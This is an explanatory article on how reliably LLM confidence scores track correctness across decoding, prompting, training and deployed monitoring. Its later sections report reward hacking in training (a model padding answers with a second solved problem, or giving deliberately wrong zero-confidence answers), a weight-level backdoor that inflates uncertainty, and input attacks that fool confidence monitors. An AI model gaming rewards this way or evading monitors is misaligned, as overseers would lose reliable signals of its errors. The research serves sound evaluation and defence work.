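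Software that treats lower values as more certain would rank SLED as by far the most confident method. The scores don't measure the quality of SLED's answers. SLED solved 77 of the 164 programming problems, compared with 57 for greedy decoding, and its average negative log-likelihood on them was −4,218.55. A check that rejects any negative log-likelihood below zero would catch this error, but DoLa's scores would pass because they stayed at zero or above.

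### Temperature and repeated samples

For metrics that only count how many sampled answers agree, it doesn't matter whether an engine reports raw or processed values. They still depend on temperature, which affects how often the samples agree. In the Sydney example without top-p, the chances are:

| Temperature | One sample is "Sydney" | Ten samples are all "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
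| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.926 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.94 |

If all ten samples agree, the entropy of their meanings is zero. At a temperature of 0.1, all ten would agree about 94% of the time, even though the model's raw probability for the wrong answer, "Sydney", is only 0.50. The rate would be the same if Sydney were the capital.

Very low temperatures also hide differences between questions. At 0.1, a question on which the model gives its top answer a raw probability of 0.95 would nearly always get zero entropy, the same as the Sydney question. As more right and wrong answers tie at zero, AUROC moves towards 0.5.

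Temperature may have little effect on ranking within the range people commonly use. Testoni and Calixto tested semantic entropy on 1,810 medical questions in *Mind the Gap*, which has the same title as the earlier study of spaces before answer letters. They sampled ten answers per question from each of ten open models and grouped them by the option chosen. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, or on its calibration.

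The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to reason, whose accuracy and calibration both got worse at the higher temperature. Its ECE at temperature 1.0 was the highest of the ten models (0.119), but so was its AUROC (0.898). Its semantic entropy was therefore very good for ranking answers but a poor estimate of how many were right.

These results are good evidence that semantic entropy can remain useful when the temperature changes. They don't cover temperatures near zero, where the samples would agree most. Testoni and Calixto also shuffled the answer options before each sample, which can make a model's answers vary even at a low temperature. They report how well the metric performed rather than its average value, so the entropy itself may have changed more than its usefulness did.

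Hashimoto and colleagues found something similar for token-based metrics in a smaller test. For mean token entropy on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average prediction-rejection ratio was 22.48 with sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2, 22.72 with greedy decoding, and 23.21 with top-p sampling. So moderate randomness seems to leave the ranking of answers mostly unchanged.

### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

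A developer who runs an open model can read log-probabilities at any point in the pipeline. Users of a commercial model get only what the provider returns, which can depend on the model, the output format and the exact wording of the request.

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several GPT-5 models, which are no longer the company's newest. GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4 all returned log-probabilities for the tokens they wrote, at least when the user requested them in the right field. Requests that used only a different field succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. Requesting two or more alternatives at each position caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1, although it worked on GPT-5.4 in a later test.

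Reasoning is a bigger obstacle to getting log-probabilities. The thread quotes an error message from OpenAI's software, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and its example request turned reasoning off. Developers may therefore have to rely on repeated samples or the model's stated confidence to measure uncertainty in an answer that follows reasoning.

Enforcing a JSON format can also remove the log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted to use them as a confidence signal for classification. GPT-5.1 returned nine values when no format was required, but an empty list when JSON was enforced. GPT-5.2 had the same problem, but GPT-4.1 returned the values in both cases.

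A confidence monitor that sums an empty list of log-probabilities gets 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. Unless the monitor checks for empty lists, missing data would look like complete certainty.

Users of a commercial model may not know which sampling settings apply. One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* noted that earlier GPT-5 models had rejected any top-p other than 0.98. Later ones accepted other values, but the participant suspected that the software might be ignoring them. If so, a developer could think two sets of samples came from different settings when both came from the same one. These observations come from users' tests, not from OpenAI's statements about what it supports, and the company may have changed the behaviour since.

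## What happens when confidence is the target of optimisation or attack

In most of the experiments so far, uncertainty changed as a side effect of a prompt, a document or a sampling setting. But developers can also select prompts that produce low uncertainty or train a model to be more certain, and attackers can try to change its confidence scores. A metric that tracks correctness fairly well in ordinary use may stop doing so when people optimise or attack it, because they can find ways to improve the score that have nothing to do with correct answers.

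### Choosing prompts without labels

A developer with twenty candidate prompts and no correctness labels can't measure accuracy but can measure entropy. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, tested a selection method for this situation. They wrote 20 templates (prompts with a gap for the question) for each of eight datasets and ran them on 500 unlabelled examples per dataset. They then chose the template with the highest mutual information between the input and the model's answer:

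mutual information = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the separate answer distributions

The first term is high when the model gives different answers to different inputs, so templates that make it give the same answer to everything score lower. The second term is ordinary entropy averaged over the examples, so the formula gives confident answers a higher score.

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and half of the reviews are positive:

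| Template | Model's behaviour | Average entropy | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for every review | 0.06 | 0 | 50% |
| B | Gives the right label a probability of 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 100% |
| C | Gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0% |

Choosing the template with the lowest entropy would pick A, even though the model's answers under A don't depend on the review. Mutual information correctly ranks B above A. But if the wording of C leads the model to swap the two labels, mutual information ranks C above both, because the formula doesn't take into account which label is right.

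With real templates and GPT-3 175B, the largest of the eight models tested, the template the method chose closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. It beat the average on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. When only a few examples were available, the method did better than choosing by accuracy on the same number of labelled examples, but choosing by accuracy was often better when there were more.

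The correlation between mutual information and accuracy was positive on every dataset for GPT-3 175B, ranging from 0.33 to 0.92. It was less reliable for smaller models. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, it was −0.50 on a set of yes/no reading questions and −0.46 on a test of cause and effect, so templates with higher mutual information tended to be less accurate. The method also did poorly on two datasets where almost no template beat guessing, because it can only choose among the candidate templates.

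Sorensen and colleagues expected the method to work because they had reason to think GPT-3 was well calibrated. The result is harder to apply to current chat models because, in the study of 30 open models described earlier, instruction-tuned models had at least twice the calibration error of base models. It also isn't settled whether prompts should be chosen for high or low entropy. Sorensen and colleagues note that an earlier method for choosing the order of worked examples in a prompt used the same average entropy but picked the orders that made it high.

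### Steering a prompt optimiser by semantic entropy

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Optimization for Open-Ended Tasks*, let the direction depend on the task. They started with existing prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that a judge model scores highly. For each candidate, they sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and adjusted the judge's score:

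adjusted score = judge's score + α × preference × (semantic entropy − threshold)

The constant α sets the weight of entropy. The preference is +1 if the task seems to benefit from varied answers, −1 if it seems to benefit from consistent ones, and 0 if neither is clear. The method determines the preference by trying both cautious and creative instructions and checking which kind the judge scores higher.

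They also divide the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups found. Ten answers that split evenly between two meanings therefore get a score of 1, the same as ten answers with ten different meanings. This loses information that would help detect when a model's answers are guesses.

The results are win rates from GPT-4o's comparisons of paired answers, so they measure one model's preferences and not accuracy. Adding the entropy term raised the win rate in 48 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 15, with an average gain of 0.42 percentage points. The published win rates all fit multiples of 1/160, so each probably comes from 160 judgments, and the average gain would be less than one judgment. A second table in the paper is supposed to summarise the same win rates, but it gives gains of nearly two points for writing where the win rates show gains of less than one point.

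A preliminary test is more informative about choosing prompts for their low entropy. The table shows coherence scores on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with semantic entropy in brackets.

| Model | No style instruction | Cautious | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 (0.73) | 0.79 (0.82) | 0.26 (1.13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 (0.69) | 0.74 (0.87) | 0.26 (1.32) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.36 (0.79) | 0.41 (1.06) | 0.27 (1.28) |
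| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.49 (0.53) | 0.75 (0.66) | 0.44 (1.23) |

In all four models, the prompt without a style instruction had the lowest entropy, but the cautious prompt gave more coherent text, so choosing between them by entropy alone would have picked the less coherent text every time. On two safety tests, the cautious prompt had both the highest safety rate and the lowest entropy (once in a tie) for all four models. With the same models and prompt styles, low entropy was therefore a good guide to safety but a poor one to coherence.

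### Training a model to be more certain

The strongest case for confidence as a guide to better answers comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a formula gives each one a score called a reward, and the software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded low average token entropy across the whole response, without using the correct answers in training.

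Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five tests. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Reward for format only | Reward for low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Competition problems (MATH500) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| High-school contest (AMC) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Harder contest (AIME) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
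| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The middle column is included because models often lose marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format. If training only fixed the format, the last two columns would be about equal. The entropy reward did better than the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations, so it usually improved more than just the format.

Some of the gain still had little to do with confidence. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained this model with random rewards, its average accuracy over the five tests rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, compared with 57.7% with the entropy reward. About a third of the improvement therefore appeared even when the reward carried no information. For every test except school mathematics, they also trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On school mathematics, five of the six models gained about a point or less,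 while Mistral-7B rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

A made-up example shows how rewarding confidence can improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On seven of them, its right answers have lower entropy than its wrong ones, and it is right in 60% of attempts. On the other three, its wrong answers have lower entropy, and it is right in 40% of attempts. It averages 5.4 right answers out of ten. If training makes it always give the lower-entropy answer, it gets seven right, but it now gets the other three wrong every time, and with more confidence than before.

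The method thus relies on confidence tracking correctness on most questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence generally did so, but warned that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically". They also found that entropy in the last part of a response correlated with accuracy much more strongly than entropy in the first part. The entropy of the final answer alone predicted accuracy poorly, which fits Cheng and colleagues' findings for answers that follow reasoning.

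### When maximising confidence backfires

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with a related reward called self-certainty. With V tokens in the vocabulary, its value at one position is:

self-certainty = −(average of log p over all V tokens) − log V

The value is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on a few of them. It resembles DeepConf's token confidence, but uses the whole vocabulary instead of the k most likely tokens. A response's score is the average of this value over its tokens.

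Intuitor, a training method, compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. On Qwen2.5-3B, it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with correct answers reached 63.6%. Intuitor also raised the score on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas training with correct answers to mathematics problems slightly lowered that score. After Intuitor training, the model was more confident overall, and its self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did after training with correct answers.

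When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the weights to raise self-certainty directly, without comparing responses, accuracy first rose, then collapsed. The early rise suggests that self-certainty contains useful information about quality. But the weights affect every probability the model produces, so training can also raise self-certainty by making all the model's predictions more lopsided, whatever the text.

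In the normal version of Intuitor, the model under training scores its own responses, so the scorer changes along with the model. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the scorer instead, the model under training began, after about 100 steps, to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Its responses became much longer, the fixed scorer gave them higher self-certainty, and accuracy collapsed. The extra problem had the same effect as the boilerplate tokens in the earlier perplexity example, but the model learned to add it during training, without anyone suggesting it.

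Other confidence rewards failed in ways that their formulas would lead us to expect:

| Reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses quickly became short and accuracy fell |
| Average log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and performance fell |
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The model repeated one character, whatever the prompt |
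| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked at about Intuitor's level, then declined |

The first two results reflect the length effects described earlier. The total favours short responses, and the average favours predictable padding. Endless repetition has very low entropy because each new character is easy to predict from the ones before it.

The entropy results seem to contradict the gains Prabhudesai and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that they started with instruction-tuned models, whereas Zhao and colleagues started with base models, the smaller of which already produced a lot of repetition. Training length and other settings also differed. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two rewards on an instruction-tuned model, theirs had the higher average accuracy, 57.7% against 55.5%. Each group found that its own reward worked better, so it is hard to say which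 is safer in general.

Intuitor can also collapse. Its original settings led a model with seven billion parameters to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues stopped this by simplifying the system prompt, training more slowly and sampling more responses per question. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

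### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Optimising stated confidence can fail in the opposite direction, making models less confident and less accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of their rewards is the negative Brier score, which is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

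If a model gives its best answer and has a 70% chance of being right, it earns the most under this rule by reporting a confidence of 0.7, for an average reward of −0.21. But it can earn almost 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence near 0. Models trained on this reward had accuracy close to zero.

The obvious correction is to add a point for each right answer. If k sets the weight of the confidence penalty, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². For a model that is right with probability p and honestly reports c = p, the average works out as:

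average reward = p − k × p × (1 − p)

With k = 1, an honest attempt earns p² on average, which is never negative, so it is at least as good as a deliberate mistake. With k = 2, it earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On a question that the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence earns about 0.

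The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on questions that require combining information from several texts. Tan, Lin and colleagues had removed some of these texts.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With confidence penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With confidence penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
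| Confidence penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model mainly declined to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That might be the best response to a question whose source is missing, but it is scored as wrong.

Models don't always exploit an exploitable reward. The k = 2 reward left accuracy almost unchanged on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Tan, Lin and colleagues don't establish exactly when the problem appears.

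A model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. A developer who tunes a prompt only for low ECE could therefore improve the score by telling the model to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence whenever it has any doubt, even though this could reduce the number of right answers.

### Overconfidence from rewarding right answers

Training can also make a model overconfident when confidence isn't part of the reward. Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, which software calculates by comparing an answer with a known solution or running tests on a program. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on AIME problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only bins where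 confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Their explanation starts with what the reward measures. For one question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the responses that end in a right answer:

expected reward = sum of p(response) over all right responses

The model gets the maximum reward when all its probability is on correct responses, even if it is all on one of them, so the reward gives no incentive to keep some doubt. This certainty is justified on the training questions once the model reliably answers them correctly, but Ma and colleagues argue that it carries over to similar new questions, where the answer may be wrong.

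They also conclude that the best solution must put all the probability on a single response. That doesn't follow from the formula, because a model that divides its probability equally between two right responses also earns the full reward. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends on how the training proceeds as well as on the reward.

Ma and colleagues also explain why it is hard to correct overconfidence during the same training. If a model's more confident responses are more often right, making right responses more likely also raises its average confidence, while reducing overconfidence requires lowering it. Their proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce calibration error. Higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies. Still, two existing methods that combined accuracy and calibration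 goals improved calibration on AIME but lost accuracy. When Ma and colleagues separately rewarded the reasoning and the confidence statement, ECE was 0.128, down from 0.435 in the untrained model, and accuracy matched ordinary training.

With such training, the variance of Qwen3-8B's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. If nearly every response has a confidence of 0.98, small differences in confidence between prompts are unlikely to help much in choosing the one that gives better answers.

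### What training results can show about prompts

Training changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps and can alter how it responds to every question, whereas a prompt leaves the weights fixed. A collapse in training therefore doesn't show that choosing the most confident of twenty prompts would cause anything as severe. An automated optimiser that tries thousands of prompts selects more strongly for confidence than a person who tries twenty, but it can still only produce behaviour that the existing weights allow.

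The successes from rewarding confidence don't transfer directly to comparing prompts either. Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded the more confident of several responses to the same prompt. Their results suggest that, within one prompt, confident responses are often better. They didn't test whether a given level of confidence means the same accuracy under different prompts, which a comparison of prompts requires.

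The run with a fixed scorer is the closest to prompt selection, because the scoring model's weights stayed the same while the text it scored changed. It shows that a search can find text that raises a fixed model's confidence score without improving the answer. But the search trained a second model to write the responses instead of changing a prompt. The evidence that prompts alone can do this comes from the experiments on prompt wording and added documents. In one of them, irrelevant documents lowered Mistral's entropy while its answers stayed the same.

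### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers have a reason to target confidence scores if people or software use them to decide which answers to trust. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues showed that someone who can modify a model's weights can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The signal raised the model's measured uncertainty by making the probabilities of multiple-choice options nearly equal, but usually didn't change which option was most likely.

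This attack raised uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and five others 0.02 each, so the entropy is 0.49. If those probabilities change to 0.18 and 0.164, the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. The answer is still right, but a confidence monitor would probably reject it.

The attack succeeded on 100% of questions for three of the four models and on 97.2% for the fourth, with little change in accuracy. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so these rates don't measure how large the effect was. The success rate for Mistral-7B fell to 57.2% on medical questions. The defences that Zeng and colleagues tried on that model helped little. Further training on clean data left the success rate at 100%, and the most effective defence only reduced it to 76.8%.

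Zeng and colleagues didn't test an attack that lowers uncertainty, although the temperature example shows that uncertainty can also be lowered without changing the top answer. Their attack requires control over the weights, so it doesn't show what an ordinary prompt can do to an unmodified model.

Without changing the model's weights, Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to the input's wording that would lower a model's stated confidence while keeping the question's meaning roughly the same. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse.

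Unlike the backdoor, these attacks often changed the answers too. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, averaged over three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, two of the attack methods gave these results:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence (out of 100) | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
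| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

Some of the drop in confidence was therefore appropriate, because changing a right answer makes it wrong. In other cases, confidence hardly changed. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about common misconceptions without reasoning first, the second method lowered its average stated confidence only from 94.1 to 93.4, but changed 21.6% of the answers that were originally right. A monitor that checked only for a drop in confidence would have missed most of these new errors.

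The aim in both studies was to make models look less certain. The most direct evidence on attacks that make a wrong answer look more certain is still Simhi and colleagues' work on harmless preambles.

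## Confidence monitoring in deployed systems

A confidence monitor computes an uncertainty metric for each answer and compares it with a threshold. If an answer looks too uncertain, the monitor might flag it for a person to check, withhold it (researchers call this abstaining), or pass the question to a stronger, more expensive model. Otherwise, the answer goes straight to the user.

Galileo and Splunk sell observability software, which records and scores what a company's AI system does. Galileo's *Metrics Comparison* illustrates the company's Uncertainty metric with a customer support system that passes uncertain answers to human agents. Galileo scores a response by its most uncertain token:

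response uncertainty = highest token uncertainty in the response

Unlike perplexity, this score doesn't fall when predictable boilerplate surrounds the answer. But a correct answer can look uncertain when two synonyms are about equally likely, and a longer response has more places where this can happen. A prompt that asks for shorter answers could therefore lower the score without making the answers more correct.

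### Where to put the threshold

Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that produced the fewest mistakes:

mistakes = wrong answers above the threshold + right answers below it

The better threshold depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would stop 30 more wrong answers and 90 more right ones. By this rule, 0.5 is better. In a sample with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the same change would stop 30 more wrong answers and 10 more right ones, so 0.7 would be better.

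Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because thresholds based on the natural mix were lower and let more confident errors through. The natural mix is more realistic for a company, but the rule for choosing a threshold treats a missed error as no worse than a needless check. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 0.7 is the better threshold if a missed error is more than three times as bad as a needless check.

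### How a prompt change can break a monitor

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions under an old prompt and a new one. It gets 200 wrong both times, and the monitor's threshold stays the same.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Flag rate | 27% | 9% |
| Wrong answers missed | 50 | 140 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 56% | 67% |
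| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 7% | 15% |

With the new prompt, the monitor misses 140 errors instead of 50. If reviewers correct every error they see, the share of right answers that users receive falls from 95% to 86%, even though the model is right 80% of the time under both prompts. The new prompt still looks like an improvement because reviewers have a third as many answers to check and a larger share of the flagged answers are errors.

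No one can detect this from the flagged answers alone. Suppose the new prompt had corrected 140 of the 200 errors, and the monitor had flagged the remaining 60 along with 30 correct answers. The flag rate would again be 9%, and 67% of the flagged answers would again be wrong, but no errors would reach users. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check answers the monitor did not flag.

A company could instead flag the least confident 27% of answers, whatever their scores. This would keep the number of checks constant when a prompt raises every score, but reviewers would have just as much work after a prompt that corrected most of the errors. Resetting the threshold using answers labeled right or wrong is more informative, though it only helps if the new scores still rank wrong answers below right ones.

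### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some errors are so confident that no practical threshold would catch them. In their work on harmless preambles, Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. To select these questions, they collected six answers to each one, one generated by choosing the most likely token at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and kept those it consistently answered correctly.

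Simhi and colleagues then put one of two preambles before each question. One was the child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test, and it included deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

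Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. Some of these are unavoidable, because no threshold can fully separate right and wrong answers when their scores overlap. It is more worrying that some errors scored so high. With the child's preamble, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.9 would miss about a fifth of the instruction-tuned model's errors, and it would also block every right answer with a lower score.

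The larger Gemma-2-27B's errors were about as confident as those of the nine-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

The confident errors weren't just random noise either. Simhi and colleagues measured how far they overlapped between the two preambles:

overlap = questions with a confident error under both / questions with a confident error under at least one

When confidence was measured by token probability, the confident errors under the two preambles overlapped by 18% to 36% across six models and two question sets. Randomly chosen errors overlapped by 3% to 13%. Some questions therefore seem prone to confident errors under either preamble, although most of the confident errors occurred under only one.

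A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary prompts, including instructions to be truthful. The three base models, with seven to nine billion parameters, answered about two thirds of TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts, and about a third of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. When instructed to be accurate, they got 4% to 5% of those TriviaQA questions wrong, and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

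These figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six, so a new prompt could only lower the score. They leave out questions that the new prompt might have corrected, so they don't show that asking for accuracy makes a model less accurate overall. The test of knowledge also included three worked examples, while the later prompts included only one, and this difference may explain some of the changed answers.

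To check that their test measured what the model knew, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the model's errors by shifting its internal activity towards the pattern typical of right answers. This can work reliably only if the model has the right answer stored somewhere. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had got wrong in all six attempts. The test therefore separates two kinds of error, though most errors of both kinds were not corrected.

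The follow-up classed an error as high-certainty if its certainty score exceeded a threshold. Between 9% and 43% of errors met this definition, apparently counting only errors on questions the model knew. For the three base models, that would be at most about 6% of the questions they knew. Such errors may therefore be fairly rare overall, but a confidence monitor would miss them. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on high-certainty errors, and it outperformed general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

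### GPT-4o and the stock market

Confidence can still carry useful information in a difficult, realistic task. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on past news rather than in a live system. The model classified 100,000 Reuters news items as good or bad for a company's share price. The study used only items published after the model's training data ended, so that the data would not include the outcomes.

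The model answered A for good news or B for bad news. Chen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1 and calculated:

inner confidence = |p(A) − 0.5|

A value of 0 means a toss-up and 0.5 means certainty. An answer counted as correct if the share price moved in the predicted direction between that day's open and close.

Within one prompt, more confident answers were more often correct. Accuracy rose steadily from about 51% in the least confident fifth of the answers, barely better than guessing, to 64.7% in the most confident fifth, where more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

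The correctness labels are rough because the articles came out between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so the day's price change includes movements from before publication. Some articles may have reported those movements, which would make those articles easy to classify.

The ranking was much more useful than the probabilities. In later tests with slightly different prompts, average inner confidence was about 0.48, meaning the model gave its chosen letter a probability of about 0.98. A monitor that accepted every answer with a probability above 0.9 would have accepted most answers.

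Chen and colleagues also simulated a trading strategy that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against them after bad news. Each month, they set the confidence threshold to the one that would have worked best over the previous three months. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by how much returns varied, so higher is better.

| News used | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
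|---|---|---|
| All items | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Daily trading would be expensive, so a real investor would earn less. The comparison still suggests that token probabilities helped identify the predictions worth using. Stated confidence brought no clear benefit, and the fall in the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 3.71 was not statistically significant.

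Fixed thresholds gave a similar result. Dropping the 10% of items with the lowest inner confidence raised the Sharpe ratio to 4.87, while dropping the 10% with the lowest stated confidence left it almost unchanged at 4.27. The items dropped for low stated confidence would have earned about 22% a year.

GPT-4o reported a confidence of exactly 0.8 more than 35% of the time. If a monitor used stated confidence, moving its threshold from just below 0.8 to just above it would change how it handled over a third of the answers. Stated confidence also depended on which letter the model happened to write. Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt 100 times on each of 500 items where the model's probabilities were close to even. For the same item, its stated confidence averaged 0.034 higher after it wrote A than after it wrote B.

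Prompts could shift inner confidence too. Average inner confidence was 0.480 when the prompt stated that most analysts agreed about a company's prospects and 0.476 when it stated that most disagreed. Statements about whether analysts agreed on the meaning of the news had a similar effect. Putting words such as "clarity" and "conviction", or "doubt" and "anxiety", before the question made no significant difference.

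Chen and colleagues see this as rational behaviour, because agreement among analysts suggests that the news is easier to interpret. But they added the same statement to every item, whether or not analysts really agreed, so it couldn't help the model tell easy items from hard ones. They don't report accuracy under these prompts, so it's unclear whether the model's answers improved along with its confidence.

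A difference of 0.004 is small, but the scores are so close together that it can affect which answers cross a threshold. Chen and colleagues place the two averages at the 65th and 59th percentiles of the scores from the original prompt. These percentiles warrant some caution, because the prompts with added words had higher averages but percentiles no higher than 61.

### What vendors advise

Some advice to developers treats uncertainty as a fault to remove. Splunk's *Reducing Hesitation and Uncertainty* uses the prompt "Tell me about climate change", to which a model replies that some people blame humans, others think it's natural, and it's hard to say. Splunk lists high uncertainty and high prompt perplexity among the symptoms and recommends four changes:

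- Add context, such as an instruction to assume that human activity drives climate change.
- Lower the temperature and limit sampling to the most likely tokens.
- Ask for a single, definitive explanation, or specify whose view the answer should give.
- Automatically reject responses with uncertainty above a threshold.

Some of this is good advice. The model's reply is poor, the added statement is true, and asking for the causes "according to scientists" makes the question clearer. The experiment that blanked out parts of medical and science questions suggests that relevant information can both lower uncertainty and improve accuracy.

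However, Splunk's guide has no step for checking whether the new answers are correct. An instruction to assume something false might lower uncertainty just as much. The steps can also work against each other, because the new wording may lower the score that the automatic filter uses. A team that revised its prompts this way and kept its old threshold could end up in the same situation as the invented example.

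Lowering the temperature may affect the score only indirectly, because Splunk's sample code calls GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, which Chen and colleagues say returns raw probabilities.

An earlier version of Galileo's *Reducing Hesitation and Uncertainty* gives almost identical advice. The latest version no longer lists high uncertainty as a symptom or recommends automatic rejection, but Galileo still tells developers that added context should reduce uncertainty and perplexity, and doesn't tell them to check correctness either.

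Both companies recommend correctness checks elsewhere. Galileo's description of its Uncertainty metric advises customers to use it alongside correctness metrics and warns that very low uncertainty may mean the model is repeating memorised patterns. Splunk's *Fixing Hallucinations and Factual Errors* recommends comparing responses with known facts and auditing them regularly. Splunk also suggests rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with treating hesitation as a fault. The advice as a whole is better than the guide on hesitation, but a developer who reads only that guide would miss the most important step, which is checking whether the answers are correct.

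The meaning of the metrics isn't always clear. Galileo's comparison table defines Prompt Perplexity as how surprising the prompt is to the model, while a Galileo blog post describes it as a measure of uncertainty in the model's responses. A familiar prompt can still lead to a wrong answer, so a developer who relies on the second definition could mistake a low score for evidence that the response is reliable.

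Splunk has deprecated the Uncertainty and Prompt Perplexity metrics, according to its *Evaluators Comparison*, and tells customers to use others instead, although its guide on hesitation still relies on the deprecated ones. The cloud provider DigitalOcean has also deprecated Prompt Perplexity, according to its *Release Note*. Neither company gives a reason in these notices, so the decisions may be unrelated to how well the metrics predict errors.

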